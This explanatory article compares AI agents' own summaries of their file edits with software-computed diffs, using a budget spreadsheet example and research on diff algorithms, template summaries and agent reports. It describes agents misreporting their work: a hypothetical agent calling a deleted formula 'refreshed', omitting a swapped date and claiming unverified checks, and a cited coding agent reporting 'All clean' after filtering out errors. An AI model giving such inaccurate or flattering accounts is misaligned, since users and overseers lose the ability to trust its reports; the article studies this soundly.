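# Change summaries written by a language model compared with computed diffs

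## Two ways to tell a user what an agent changed

An AI agent is a language model (a program that writes text in response to requests) connected to tools that let it act on files, for example by opening a spreadsheet, changing its contents and saving the result. Some agents grew out of tools for programmers. Marketing and data staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using the company's programming agent for other work. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* presents Cowork as the result, an agent for non-technical tasks in a person's own files and folders. Cowork plans and carries out the work by itself and, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), updates the user on its progress. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Excel, edits the workbook directly by default, and Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* lists updating budgets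 first among its uses. Google (2026) announced in April that its Gemini models could build and edit entire spreadsheets from plain-language requests.

Users of these products don't need to read code. The user types a request, the agent changes the file, and the user then has to find out what changed. A language model can describe the changes in ordinary sentences, or software can compare the file before and after and list the differences without using a language model. Libnanews' *AI agents at work*, an article for office users, makes the same distinction between what the tool reports and what the application has recorded.

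### A small budget, before and after

Suppose an event organiser keeps a budget that lists five suppliers in alphabetical order, with a formula at the bottom that totals the costs. The organiser asks an agent to change the catering cost to 4,650 and sort the rows by cost, highest first. This table shows the budget before the agent's work on the left and afterwards on the right.

| Supplier | Cost | Deposit date | Supplier | Cost | Deposit date |
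|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catering | 4,200 | 2 April | Venue | 6,000 | 1 March |
| Insurance | 350 | 10 April | Catering | 4,650 | 2 April |
| Printing | 650 | 3 May | Sound | 3,100 | 20 April |
| Sound | 3,100 | 20 April | Printing | 650 | 5 March |
| Venue | 6,000 | 1 March | Insurance | 350 | 10 April |
| Total (formula) | 14,300 | | Total (typed number) | 14,750 | |

A file's before state is its saved content immediately before the agent starts work, and its after state is its saved content immediately after the agent finishes. The timing matters in a shared file. If someone saves the before state too early and a colleague corrects a price before the agent starts, a comparison will count that correction among the agent's changes.

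Someone also has to save the state from before the change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, the help page for a spreadsheet add-in, advises users to duplicate the file before important work. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes the agent partly responsible. It lists backing up the state and clearly documenting the actions taken among the precautions for irreversible steps.

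A diff is the list of differences that software computes by comparing the before state with the after state. GNU's *What Comparison Means*, a page from the manual of a program that compares text files, describes one way to think of those differences, as the lines that someone would have to delete, insert or change in one file to produce the other. In a spreadsheet, the units are cells, rows and formulas. Each entry in a diff is a computed change, which gives the item, its place, its old value and its new value. The diff for the budget has four computed changes.

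| Computed change | Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Catering, cost | 4,200 | 4,650 |
| c2 | Order of the rows | By supplier name | By cost, highest first |
| c3 | Total, content of the cell | Formula adding the five costs | Typed number 14,750 |
| c4 | Printing, deposit date | 3 May | 5 March |

The organiser asked for c1 and c2, but nobody asked for c3 or c4. The agent caused c4 by swapping the day and month. The date 3/5 means 3 May in Britain and 5 March in the United States.

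A list this short depends on alignment, the step that matches parts of the before state to parts of the after state. Software that compared cells only by position would report sixteen changed cells here, because the sort moved every row.

A diff shows what changed, but not whether the changes are right. *ACE*, a 2026 paper on an agent that edits slide decks, handles these separately. Its software compares the user's original deck with the current one, never with a reference answer, so the entries (labelled Added, Removed or Modified) read as "what the agent changed". A separate judge decides whether those edits carry out the instruction. In the budget, the entries for c1 and c4 have the same form, and only a person who knows when the printer's deposit is due can tell that one of the changes is a mistake.

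### The agent's own account

When the agent finishes, it sends the organiser this message: "I updated catering to 4,650, refreshed the total, sorted the suppliers and checked the deposit dates."

A change summary is any plain-language account of what changed, whoever or whatever wrote it. This one is also a self-report, because the agent described its own work from what was in its context (the request, the parts of the file it had read, and the steps it had taken), without a diff. One prompt that OpenAI suggests on the help page for its add-in tells the model to update a table "and then list exactly what changed". A user who enters this prompt is asking for a complete list, but the response is still a self-report unless the product runs a comparison in the background and supplies the result. On the same page, OpenAI warns that outputs may be incomplete or incorrect and tells users to review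 the changed cells.

An action log is the software's record of every operation the agent carried out, including those that changed nothing, such as opening a sheet or reading a column. If an agent types a wrong number and then restores the old one, the action log records both edits, but the diff shows no change. Libnanews mentions the activity log in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which can include screenshots of the agent's steps if the organisation has configured it to keep them. The article advises using such a log to understand how the agent proceeded and checking the file itself for proof that it is correct.

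Who writes the log matters as much as what is in it. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* describes a setting under which Claude records its actions at each turn in a separate "Claude Log" tab in the workbook. This is closer to a running self-report than an action log, because Claude creates the tab, and the page suggests asking for it if it fails to appear. The same page mentions audit telemetry, which is activity data that the software sends to the customer's own monitoring system. This fits the definition of an action log much better, but only enterprise customers can get it.

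Excel's built-in change history falls somewhere between an action log and a diff. It lists edits as people or programs make them. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* explains that each entry shows who made the edit, what it was, when it happened and the cell's previous value. MrExcel's *Excel 2024* gives an example in which someone types a new value into cell B5 and formulas in many other cells recalculate, but the history records only the change to B5. A comparison of the two saved versions would also show the recalculated cells.

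Copilot can describe this history in words. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* gives "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?" as an example question. The answer summarizes Copilot's own work but is not purely a self-report, because Copilot bases it on recorded edits and can report only those in the history.

### Setting the message against the diff

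The organiser's message has four parts and the diff has four entries, but only two of the parts match an entry. "Updated catering to 4,650" describes c1 correctly. "Sorted the suppliers" is a true but loose description of c2. The rows were already in order of supplier name, and a colleague who had not seen the request could take the phrase to mean alphabetical order, though the organiser knows which order to expect.

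"Refreshed the total" is a misdescription, a statement that refers to a real change but gets it wrong. Refreshing a total means letting its formula run again on the new figures. Catering had gone up by 450, and the formula would have produced 14,750 if the agent had left it alone. Instead, the agent deleted the formula and typed in the number. The figure is correct and the sheet looks right, but the total will no longer update. If the sound company raises its price from 3,100 to 3,300, the true sum will be 14,950 and the cell will still show 14,750. Libnanews warns office users that a correct sum can hide a deleted formula and spoil the next update. Microsoft sells a program, Spreadsheet Compare, that reports the differences between two workbooks. Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare* gives manually entered totals as an example of the problems the program can help find.

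The swapped date, c4, is an omission, meaning a computed change that no sentence of the summary mentions. It would also be easy to miss by eye, because 5 March looks plausible among the other dates and the Printing row has moved from third place to fourth, so the old and new dates are not in the same position. The organiser now has a date for the printer's deposit that is almost two months too early.

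"Checked the deposit dates" is a process claim, a statement about what the agent did or checked. Such a claim need not leave any trace in the after state, so a diff cannot confirm or refute it. An action log might show that the agent read the date column, but the agent could have read it without checking it against anything. The phrase also doesn't count as a mention of c4, because it reports no change to any date. Most readers would take it to mean that the dates are fine, so the only part of the message about the dates reassures them about the column that contains the error.

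The message avoids another kind of error, the invented change, which appears in the summary but not in the diff. If the agent had also claimed to remove a duplicate supplier, the diff would show the claim to be false, because the same five suppliers would appear before and after. Unlike a process claim, a claimed change should be visible in the file, so its absence is evidence against the claim.

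Coverage is the share of computed changes that at least one sentence of the summary mentions. Here it is three out of four. That includes c3, which the summary describes wrongly, so a summary could have full coverage and still be misleading about every change.

The message's faults are hard to notice because they concern the two changes that nobody requested, and the organiser has no expectations to check those against. The organiser asked for c1 and c2, could check both at a glance, and would find the message right about both.

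### Complete within limits

The diff contains all four changes, including the two that the message obscures. Libnanews makes the general point with a smaller case, in which the statement "no lines deleted" is weaker evidence than a comparison of the identifiers in the file before and after. But a diff is complete only for what the software compares. If it compared only displayed values, it would show c3 going from 14,300 to 14,750, as it would have with the formula intact, and would not show that the formula had been deleted. Spreadsheet Compare therefore uses different colours for entered values and calculated values. In Microsoft's example, a yearly total changes partly because the fourth-quarter figures are final and partly because someone has corrected a formula that used to leave that quarter out. The new total alone would not reveal the correction.

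Excel's change history also has gaps. It covers cell values and formulas, including sorting, but Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* lists formatting, charts, PivotTable operations (a PivotTable is Excel's tool for regrouping data into summary tables) and hiding or filtering cells as changes it does not currently show. Previous values can also be missing when code or an add-in made the edit. Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel are both add-ins, so previous values may well be missing for edits made by an agent. If that happened with c4, the organiser would see that Printing's deposit date is now 5 March, but not the previous date of 3 May that would alert them to a problem.

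These limits also affect what counts as an error in a summary. Suppose the agent had put the budget's headings in bold and mentioned it in the summary. A check against a diff that ignores formatting would count that true sentence as an invented change, and would not count leaving it out as an omission. A diff of one file also misses what the agent did elsewhere. If the agent also emailed the printer, the mailbox would show it, but a comparison of two versions of the budget would not.

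Computed diffs can also be hard for users to read. Programmers work with diffs routinely, but a person who keeps a budget may never have seen one, and the lists of changes can get long. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes one lookup formula that drives 500 changes. An interface that marks every altered cell would show the user 500 highlights, although the user needs to inspect only the formula. The paper proposes showing the formula, with an explanation, instead of the cells. The same problem can arise even in the small budget. Anthropic states that Claude highlights every cell it updates, and if a sort counts as an update to each cell it moves, the wrong date would be one of sixteen highlighted cells.

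The organiser can have a message that takes five seconds to read but leaves out the most important mistake, or a list that includes the mistake but may make it hard to find. Some designs try to combine the two, for instance by giving each sentence an anchor, a link to the computed changes it describes. How far can a user who will never read a raw diff rely on the message, the list, or some combination of them?

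## Computing a diff and wording it by rule

Software can produce entries c1 to c4 from the organiser's two budgets without a language model. It saves the before and after states, splits each into units such as words, rows or cells, aligns the two sets of units, and classifies whatever doesn't match as added, removed, altered or moved. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes much the same sequence and warns that errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones. For example, if the software pairs the wrong rows, the resulting list can be useless even if it compares those rows correctly.

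### The shortest list of edits in a text

Suppose the organiser's to-do list contains the line "Pay the printer by 3 May", and the agent changes it to "Pay the printer 650 by 5 March". The software compares the two lines word by word and looks for their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both lines in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "Pay the printer by". The remaining words make up the diff, which has two deletions ("3" and "May") and three insertions ("650", "5" and "March"). The original Unix diff program, from the mid-1970s, does the same with whole lines instead of words, as raygard explains in *Diff and Longest Common Subsquence (LCS) with Hunt/Szymanski and Kuo/Cross algorithms* (2022).

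An edit script is a list of deletions and insertions that turns the old version into the new one. If the old version has N words, the new one has M and the longest common subsequence has L, the script deletes N − L words and inserts M − L. Its length is therefore

D = N + M − 2L

which comes to 6 + 7 − 8 = 5 for the to-do line. N and M stay the same whichever words the software keeps, so keeping as many as possible always gives the shortest script.

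*An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) finds the shortest edit script by searching for a route through a grid. The old words run along the top and the new words down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, and a step down inserts a new one. Where an old word and a new word match, a diagonal step keeps the word. The shortest edit script is the route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest rightward and downward steps.

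Myers's method lays the old text along one side of a grid and the new text along the other, then looks for the route between opposite corners that needs the fewest edits. It finds how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, and stops when a route reaches the far corner. For each number of edits, it keeps only the furthest point on each diagonal, because a route that is further back on the same diagonal can't finish with fewer edits.

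| Edits so far | Latest step | Old words used | New words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep "Pay the printer" | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Insert "650", then keep "by" | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | Delete "3" | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Delete "May" | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | Insert "5" | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Insert "March" | 6 | 7 |

Another possible route after one edit deletes "by" instead of inserting "650". The next old word is then "3" and the next new word is "650". These don't match, so this route can't advance without another edit and covers fewer words than the first.

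The time this takes grows with the combined length of the two versions multiplied by the number of edits, so the method is fast when two long files differ in only a few places. According to Myers, a new version of Unix diff that used it usually ran two to four times faster than the older one. A variant that needs less memory took under two minutes on a 1980s computer to compare two sequences of 1.5 million bytes that differed by more than 500 edits. Speed should seldom be an obstacle when an agent has edited an ordinary office document.

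Choosing the right unit is harder. If the units are sentences, the diff for the to-do line shows one replaced sentence, and the reader has to find the new date in it. If the units are characters, the diff turns "3 May" into "5 March" by replacing "3" with "5" and "y" with "rch", because both months begin with "Ma". Both diffs are correct, but the organiser would say that 3 May had become 5 March. To report the change that way, the software has to recognise a date and treat it as one unit.

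A common subsequence also has to keep its order, so this method cannot represent a move. Suppose the organiser exports both budgets as plain text, with one row on each line, and runs diff on them. The lines for Catering, Printing and the total have changed, so they don't match. The lines for Insurance, Sound and Venue are unchanged but now come in the opposite order, so a common subsequence can keep only one of them. The diff would have five deleted lines and five inserted lines. It could keep any of the three unchanged lines, because there can be more than one longest common subsequence, as raygard points out. Lan and colleagues count moved text and paraphrase among the things that string matching commonly misses.

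### Matching rows by position or by name

The simplest way to align two tables is by position, which pairs each cell with the cell at the same address in the other version. In the budget, the sort put a different supplier in each of the five rows. All fifteen supplier cells therefore differ, as does the total cell, for sixteen differences.

The real edits are almost unrecognisable in those sixteen entries, and someone could read the whole list carefully without learning that a date was wrong. Printing's deposit date changed from 3 May to 5 March, but no entry pairs the two dates. The entry for the third row shows 3 May changing to 20 April, which is the date for Sound, and the entry for the fourth row shows 20 April changing to 5 March. Catering's old and new costs are also in separate entries.

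Matching rows by key avoids this problem. A key is a value that identifies a row regardless of its position, such as a supplier's name in this budget or a customer number in a set of records. The software collects the keys from both states and compares the two rows for each key found in both. A key found only in the before state means the row was removed, and a key found only in the after state means the row was added. The budget comparison below uses the supplier's name as the key.

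| Supplier | Row before | Row after | Cost | Deposit date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catering | 1 | 2 | 4,200 → 4,650 | Same |
| Insurance | 2 | 5 | Same | Same |
| Printing | 3 | 4 | Same | 3 May → 5 March |
| Sound | 4 | 3 | Same | Same |
| Venue | 5 | 1 | Same | Same |

The diff has four entries. Two are for changed supplier cells (c1 and c4), and one is for the changed total (c3). All five rows have also moved. Instead of listing five moves, the software can test whether the new order follows one of the columns. The costs now fall from top to bottom (6,000, 4,650, 3,100, 650, 350), so a single entry for the row order (c2) accounts for all five moves.

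The software infers a sort from the final order of the rows. Any two rows with different costs will be in ascending or descending order of cost, even if the agent was only dragging a row out of the way. Five rows have 120 possible orders, so a perfect match with the cost column is unlikely to be an accident. Even then, the software has established only that the rows are now in order of cost, and "the agent sorted them by cost" goes slightly further than that.

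Matching rows by key can also fail. If the agent had also renamed "Printing" to "Print shop", the software would have found no match for either name and would have listed one removed row and one added row. The wrong date would then have appeared among a new supplier's details, with no old date beside it to make anyone suspicious. If two suppliers had the same name, the software would have to guess which rows to match. A record number that nobody edits is a safer key than a name, but a small office spreadsheet may not have one.

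When units have no usable key, software can pair those that resemble each other most, as Lan and colleagues describe for sentences and paragraphs. Some methods measure resemblance by shared words. Others use a language model's numerical representations of meaning, which handle rewording better. A diff that uses these representations depends partly on the model's judgement, and a bad pairing can make a rewritten sentence look like a deletion and an unrelated addition.

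Comparing cells by position is sometimes the right choice. In a sheet with a column for each month, the third column means March whatever it contains, and a value that moves from March to April should count as two changed cells. Excel's own file comparison works cell by cell. *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (O'Beirne, 2013) reviews the version in the Inquire add-in, whose Compare Files command shows two open workbooks side by side. In his example, the command recognises an added column and two deleted rows as such and gives each its own entry. O'Beirne also mentions a rival product, OAK, which can insert blank rows or columns to line up the two sheets on the screen. Inserting blanks deals with added or deleted rows, but not with a sort, which leaves the same rows in a different order.

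### Documents with parts inside parts

A report or contract contains sections, a section contains paragraphs and tables, and a table contains rows. Software can represent each version of the document as a tree and compare the two trees, matching each section with its counterpart before comparing the paragraphs inside. Lan and colleagues mention this kind of alignment, from paragraphs down to sentences, as a way to avoid comparing every pair of sentences.

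A tree comparison that detects moves can describe moved text more simply than a line comparison can. If an agent moves a paragraph of payment terms from one section of a contract to another and changes "30 days" to "60 days", a line comparison lists a deleted paragraph in one place and an inserted paragraph in the other, with the new figure somewhere inside the inserted text. The tree comparison can list one moved paragraph and one changed figure.

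Research on comparing documents by their structure comes mostly from programming. In *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing*, Falleri, Morandat and colleagues (2014) argue that text comparison ignores a program's structure and fails to detect moved code. Their tool, GumTree, compares trees and does detect moves. Comparing trees takes longer than comparing lines. Finding the shortest list of edits without moves takes time proportional to the cube of the number of units, so doubling the size of a document multiplies the work by eight. Allowing moves makes the problem NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is both quick and certain to find the shortest list for every pair of trees. Tools therefore settle for a good match, and two tools can produce different lists for the same two documents, both correct. All of this also applies to trees built from other documents,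 such as contracts and slide decks.

### What a cell shows and what it contains

After matching the rows, the software still has to select what to compare within them. A spreadsheet cell has contents, which may be a formula or a value entered by a person or program. It also has a stored result and a format that controls how the result is displayed. How the diff reports the budget's total depends on which of these it compares.

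| What the diff compares | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed values | 14,300 | 14,750 |
| Cell contents | =SUM(B2:B6) | 14750 |

The first row looks like an ordinary new total, and only the second shows that the formula has gone.

Displayed values can also hide a change completely. If the budget had shown its dates as numbers, Printing's deposit would have appeared as 3/5 in the British format. If the agent had stored 5 March instead and switched the cell to the American format, the cell would still have shown 3/5, and a diff of displayed values would have had no entry for c4. O'Beirne's example contains a milder case, a staffing figure that appears as 4 in both workbooks although the stored number rose from 3.5 to 4.

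Inquire's Compare Files command avoids these traps because, like Spreadsheet Compare, it separates entered values from calculated ones. But its default list doesn't include every difference. When someone deletes a row, Excel adjusts the formulas that referred to it, so that a sum over rows 6 to 9 becomes a sum over rows 6 to 8. The command leaves out these adjustments unless the user ticks an option to include "system generated changes", a phrase that O'Beirne had to work out for himself because the help didn't explain it. Omitting the adjustments is usually sensible, since they follow from a deletion that has its own entry.

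Hunt (2009), in *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets*, goes further in separating changes to a sheet from changes in its results. His method, DiffXL, looks for structural changes, which he defines as adding, removing or altering the data or formula in a cell. A new result from an unchanged formula doesn't count, and neither does new formatting. By this definition, c3 is a structural change, but it would not have been if the existing formula had only recalculated the total.

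DiffXL divides each worksheet into rectangles. The cells in a rectangle either all share the same formula, written relative to the cell's position so that copies look identical, or contain no formula. The software records each rectangle's starting position, size and formula, if it has one. It then compares the two lists of rectangles instead of going through the sheets cell by cell. The organiser's old budget would produce one formula rectangle, the single cell with the total, and the new budget would produce none, so the loss of the formula would be obvious even in a much larger file.

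The method is weaker on c1 and c4, which replace one typed value with another. To save space, Hunt's commercial version stores a checksum for each rectangle, a short code computed from all its typed values together, instead of the values themselves. If the code changes, something in the rectangle has almost certainly changed, but the software must open both files again to find which cell. Very rarely, two different sets of values can produce the same code, and the comparison would miss the change. Hunt considers this risk negligible in most uses and recommends storing or comparing every value where a guarantee is necessary.

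### What a diff guarantees

A diff lists every difference between the two saved states at the chosen level of detail, and nothing else. Anyone can test this by applying the entries to the old state and checking that they produce the new one. For the organiser's budget, that means taking the old file, setting catering to 4,650, typing 14,750 over the total's formula, changing Printing's date to 5 March and sorting the rows by cost. The result matches the new file in every cell.

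The sixteen entries from the comparison by position pass the same test if they record cell contents. Alignment therefore does not affect whether a diff is complete, but it does affect how much of the agent's work a person can recognise in the list.

The test also shows what a diff leaves out. If the entries cover cell contents but not formatting, the rebuilt file will have the right numbers but the wrong colours. According to Hunt, macros (small programs stored in a workbook), named ranges and data connections can alter how a spreadsheet behaves even if the data and formulas in its cells stay the same. Users who rely on a diff need to know whether it covers these.

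A diff does not record why a change was made. The entry for c4 would be identical if the printer had written to bring the deposit forward to 5 March and the agent had updated the date correctly. Lan and colleagues survey research that tries to recover the purpose of an edit, such as correcting a fact or improving fluency. Most of the studies rely on people to compare the two versions and label each change, but those labels are still readers' interpretations of what the editor wanted.

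A diff doesn't show which changes matter either. *Metag* (Sundar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared research papers as submitted to a conference with the published versions, to find the changes that authors had promised their reviewers. For each of 349 such promises, the diff had an average of 928 entries, of which people judged about seven relevant. In one example, an entry records a change to the title because the conference's banner had appeared above it. The entry that answers the reviewer comes hundreds of entries later and is a few words giving the numbers of training rounds compared.

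Those figures depend on the request, since an entry that is irrelevant to one reviewer's request may matter a good deal to another's. Seven may also be too low, because two people judged each case and the dataset keeps only the entries they both chose. They chose exactly the same set just 37% of the time. If trained annotators disagree this often about which changes carry out a specific request, a comparison program without a request can hardly be expected to rank the changes by itself.

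In a smaller example, Excel's file comparison labels one entry "Formula Changed" in the staffing plan that O'Beirne uses. The old formula rounds a number to the nearest thousand and then divides by 1,000, while the new one divides by 1,000 and then rounds to the nearest whole number, so both give the same answer. The figures in that part of the sheet changed because someone had raised an entered amount from 350,000 to 400,000, which the comparison lists as a separate entry.

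Software can apply a ranking that somebody wrote beforehand. Hunt suggests a risk level for each type of change and lets users adjust these levels. Sorting a range is low risk, changing text or headers is medium, and turning a number into text is high. He also describes replacing a formula with a fixed value as a typical accident that leaves later results at high risk of being wrong. In the budget, rules like these would move c2 down the list and could move c3 up. They would do little to raise c4, because one plausible date replacing another looks like routine data entry. Hunt concedes that the ratings are subjective and asks whether three low-risk changes should add up to a low, medium or high risk.

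The diff omits anything that wasn't saved, including edits still open on the screen when the software made its copy. It also omits the agent's actions in other programs and any edits the agent later undid.

### Filling in a template

The organiser still needs something readable. The most direct way to produce it is to write a template, a fixed sentence with blanks, for each type of computed change. The software selects the template for the type of change and copies the entry's values into the blanks. Four templates are enough for the budget, with the blanks shown in capitals.

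| Change | Template | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | ROW: COLUMN changed from OLD to NEW. | Catering: cost changed from 4,200 to 4,650. |
| c2 | Rows now in order of COLUMN, DIRECTION. Previously in order of OLD COLUMN. | Rows now in order of cost, highest first. Previously in order of supplier name. |
| c3 | CELL: formula replaced by the typed number NEW. It will no longer update. | Total: formula replaced by the typed number 14,750. It will no longer update. |
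| c4 | ROW: DATE COLUMN changed from OLD to NEW. | Printing: deposit date changed from 3 May to 5 March. |

These sentences cover everything that the agent's message left out or got wrong, including the deleted formula and the swapped date. None of them mentions checking the deposit dates, because no entry in the diff could have produced such a statement.

Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, similarly generates descriptions of edits. When an editor changes a fact through the ordinary interface, the software writes a short description based on the type of edit and the items involved, for example that the editor created a claim with a certain property and value. Only the values vary between edits, so the site can show the fixed part of the description in the reader's language.

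Excel's comparison uses the simplest templates. When a user exports the results, each row gives the sheet, the cell, the old value, the new value and a stock phrase such as "Entered Value Changed" or "Deleted Row 9". Six of the thirteen rows in O'Beirne's example have the phrase "Calculated Value Changed". The reader has to work out that these six values changed because of something else on the list.

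More ambitious attempts come from software development, where programmers are supposed to attach a note, called a commit message, to each batch of changes they save. Many of these notes are poor, so researchers have tried to generate them. *Automatically documenting program changes* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) introduced DeltaDoc, a tool that uses symbolic execution to work out what a program would do across many possible inputs without running it on each one. It then condenses the result into text. DeltaDoc can therefore describe a change in a program's behaviour as well as a change in its wording. The spreadsheet equivalent would be to say that the total no longer changes when new costs are added.

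The approach depends on having a rule for everything that can occur. *Why is there a preprocessor?*, a note by programmers who tried to run DeltaDoc, reports that the tool couldn't handle several Java constructs. They got it to run by disabling those parts of the code first, but changes there could then no longer appear in the description. An office product could miss changes in the same way if it had templates for cells and rows but none for charts. When the software has no template for an entry, it should at least print a generic line, such as "Chart 2 changed".

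Weimer later co-wrote a study of whether generated descriptions help people. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) gave more than 150 participants tasks that tested their understanding of 40 fixes to real software faults, some written by people and some by machines. The machine-written fixes were slightly harder to maintain than the human ones. When Fry and colleagues added generated documentation that summarised each fix's effects and context, the machine-written fixes were the easier ones to maintain. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because the participants had to use what they read. But they could read code and had it in front of them, so the result doesn't show how the organiser would manage with sentences alone.

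### How ChangeScribe did against human messages

ChangeScribe, a tool from 2014, is the clearest example of the strengths and weaknesses of templates, because its developers compared its output with messages that people had written for the same changes. Cortés-Coy, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues describe it in *On Automatically Generating Commit Messages via Summarization of Source Code Changes*. The tool compares two versions of a Java program as trees, sorts the differences into types and fills in a template for each type. For example, it describes a renamed method (a named block of code) as "Rename buckets method with getBuckets". Each message starts with an overview of the changes as a whole, then lists the individual changes by file.

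The study used 50 batches of changes from six open-source projects. For each batch they reviewed, participants studied the diff, wrote their own message, and then rated the original developer's message and ChangeScribe's without being told which was which. The 23 participants, all with programming experience, produced 119 evaluations. The researchers discarded 12 of these, about a tenth, because the participant's own message showed that they had misunderstood the change. The remaining 107 gave these results.

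| | Original developers' messages | ChangeScribe's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Missing no information | 21% | 60% |
| Missing essential information | 40% | 16% |
| No unnecessary information | 86% | 25% |
| A lot of unnecessary information | 5% | 27% |
| Easy to read and understand | 71% | 39% |
| Hard to read and understand | 10% | 17% |
| Average length | 5 lines | 43 lines |

The templates were clearly better on completeness but clearly worse on brevity and ease of reading. Participants were almost evenly split overall, preferring the generated message in 51% of cases. Cortés-Coy and colleagues also report that it was the preferred message for 62% of large batches and 54% of small ones. Both figures are higher than the overall one, so they must count something different. They seem to count batches of changes instead of individual evaluations, since the figure for small batches is 7 out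 of 13, a majority of one batch.

People who chose the human message tended to say that it was simpler and gave them the general idea. One participant wrote that the extra detail "just adds noise to the real purpose of commenting". Those who chose the generated message liked its fuller account of the changes. The researchers had set the tool to favour completeness, so a different setting would have given different numbers. After seeing a few messages, participants may also have guessed which ones came from a machine. The percentages come from Java programmers and don't apply to people who keep budgets, but the trade-off between simplicity and completeness probably does, because it comes from writing at least one line for every change.

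### Why the sentences stay true, and when they don't

A template sentence takes its facts from one entry in the diff, so it can't state a value that isn't in the file or describe a change that isn't in the diff. If every entry goes through a template, the summary includes every change in the diff. A mistake in a template, such as swapping "from" and "to", would affect every sentence of that type, which makes it much easier to notice and correct than an occasional slip in free prose.

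This holds only as long as the template restates the entry, and ChangeScribe's overview does more than that. One example includes the phrase that the methods in the batch "indicate that a new feature is planned". The changes listed underneath add error handling, a test for it, and a stand-in component that the test uses. The tool printed the phrase because the number of empty or placeholder methods met a threshold. Nothing in the two versions records what anyone was planning. Another stock phrase, that a small batch "does not change the system significantly", is used when the batch involves fewer than three methods. By that reasoning, c3 would be insignificant because it affects just one cell.

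The template for c3 also includes a remark that the total will no longer update, which is safe to add because it is true of every typed number. Calling c3 a mistake would be a guess, since some people replace a formula with its result on purpose, for example to freeze a final figure.

### Long and flat

With four changes, the template sentences are easy to read. But each entry in the diff adds a sentence, so at ten words each, the 928 entries in a typical Metag comparison would come to more than 9,000 words. The template also presents every change as equally important, so the sentence about Printing's date stands out no more than the one about the cost of catering. A person telling a colleague about the budget would probably start with whatever was surprising.

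Shortening the list by rule means that some changes are omitted again. ChangeScribe lets the user set a threshold and drops any class (a larger unit of code) whose changes affect too small a share of the methods elsewhere in the batch. In Cortés-Coy and colleagues' example, a threshold of 17% reduces a message about three files to one file. A spreadsheet version might count how many formulas depend on each changed cell. It would keep the cost of catering, which was part of the old total, and drop Printing's deposit date, which no formula uses.

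Merging similar changes into one sentence loses less information than cutting them. If an agent adds 3% to the cost of 200 suppliers, a rule can check that every new cost is 1.03 times the old one and print one sentence for all of them. Any supplier that doesn't fit the pattern gets its own sentence, so an error in one row would stand out more than in the full list. But someone has to think of each pattern in advance, and a loose pattern can hide an important change. "Deposit date changed in 40 rows" would be true even if the agent had moved 39 deposits at the organiser's request and mistakenly swapped the day and month in the fortieth.

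## Reports an agent writes about its own work

The agent's message to the organiser covers four pieces of work in one line, much as a colleague would, without the stiffness of template sentences. A language model can write like this because it has no diff entries to restate. Without a diff, what it can report depends on the information it received while the agent was working.

### What the model writes from

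An agent works in a loop. The model starts with a context that contains little more than the organiser's request. It writes a tool call, which is an instruction to other software, such as "put 4650 in cell B2". The software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, which may be the contents of some cells, an error, or a bare confirmation that the call succeeded. The model then uses the longer context to write the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a call, and that message is the report.

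For the budget, the context might contain the following.

| Change | What the context might contain |
|---|---|
| c1, catering's cost | The request, and a call that writes 4650 |
| c2, order of the rows | The request, and a call that sorts the rows |
| c3, the total | A call that writes 14750. The old formula appears only if the agent read the cell's contents and not just its displayed value |
| c4, Printing's deposit date | No trace of the new date, if the spreadsheet software turned 3/5 into 5 March while writing the rows |

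If the agent had read the formula, the model had the information it needed to report c3 accurately, and "refreshed the total" was a bad choice of words. If the agent had read only displayed values, nothing in the context showed that there had been a formula.

The change to the date is harder to report. Suppose the agent wrote the sorted rows back as text and the spreadsheet software read 3/5 as March 5 instead of 3 May. The new date would be in the file but not in the context, so the model could mention it only by guessing. Opening the saved file again would bring the new date into the context, but the model would still have to notice that it differed from a date it had read many steps earlier.

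An agent can also base its report on only part of a program's output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and formatting faults. The agent filtered the output down to one line, which contained the number of files checked and a note that the program had applied no fixes. It then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The line showed that the program had run, but the filter would have hidden any faults listed elsewhere in the output.

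### Damage that nobody asked for

Unnoticed edits matter more if they are common. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much language models damage documents over a long series of edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains real documents and five to ten editing tasks that a second instruction can reverse.

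In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

Software written for each field makes the comparison. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not lower it.

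The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and tested 19 models. This table gives the scores of the three best, where 100 means the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

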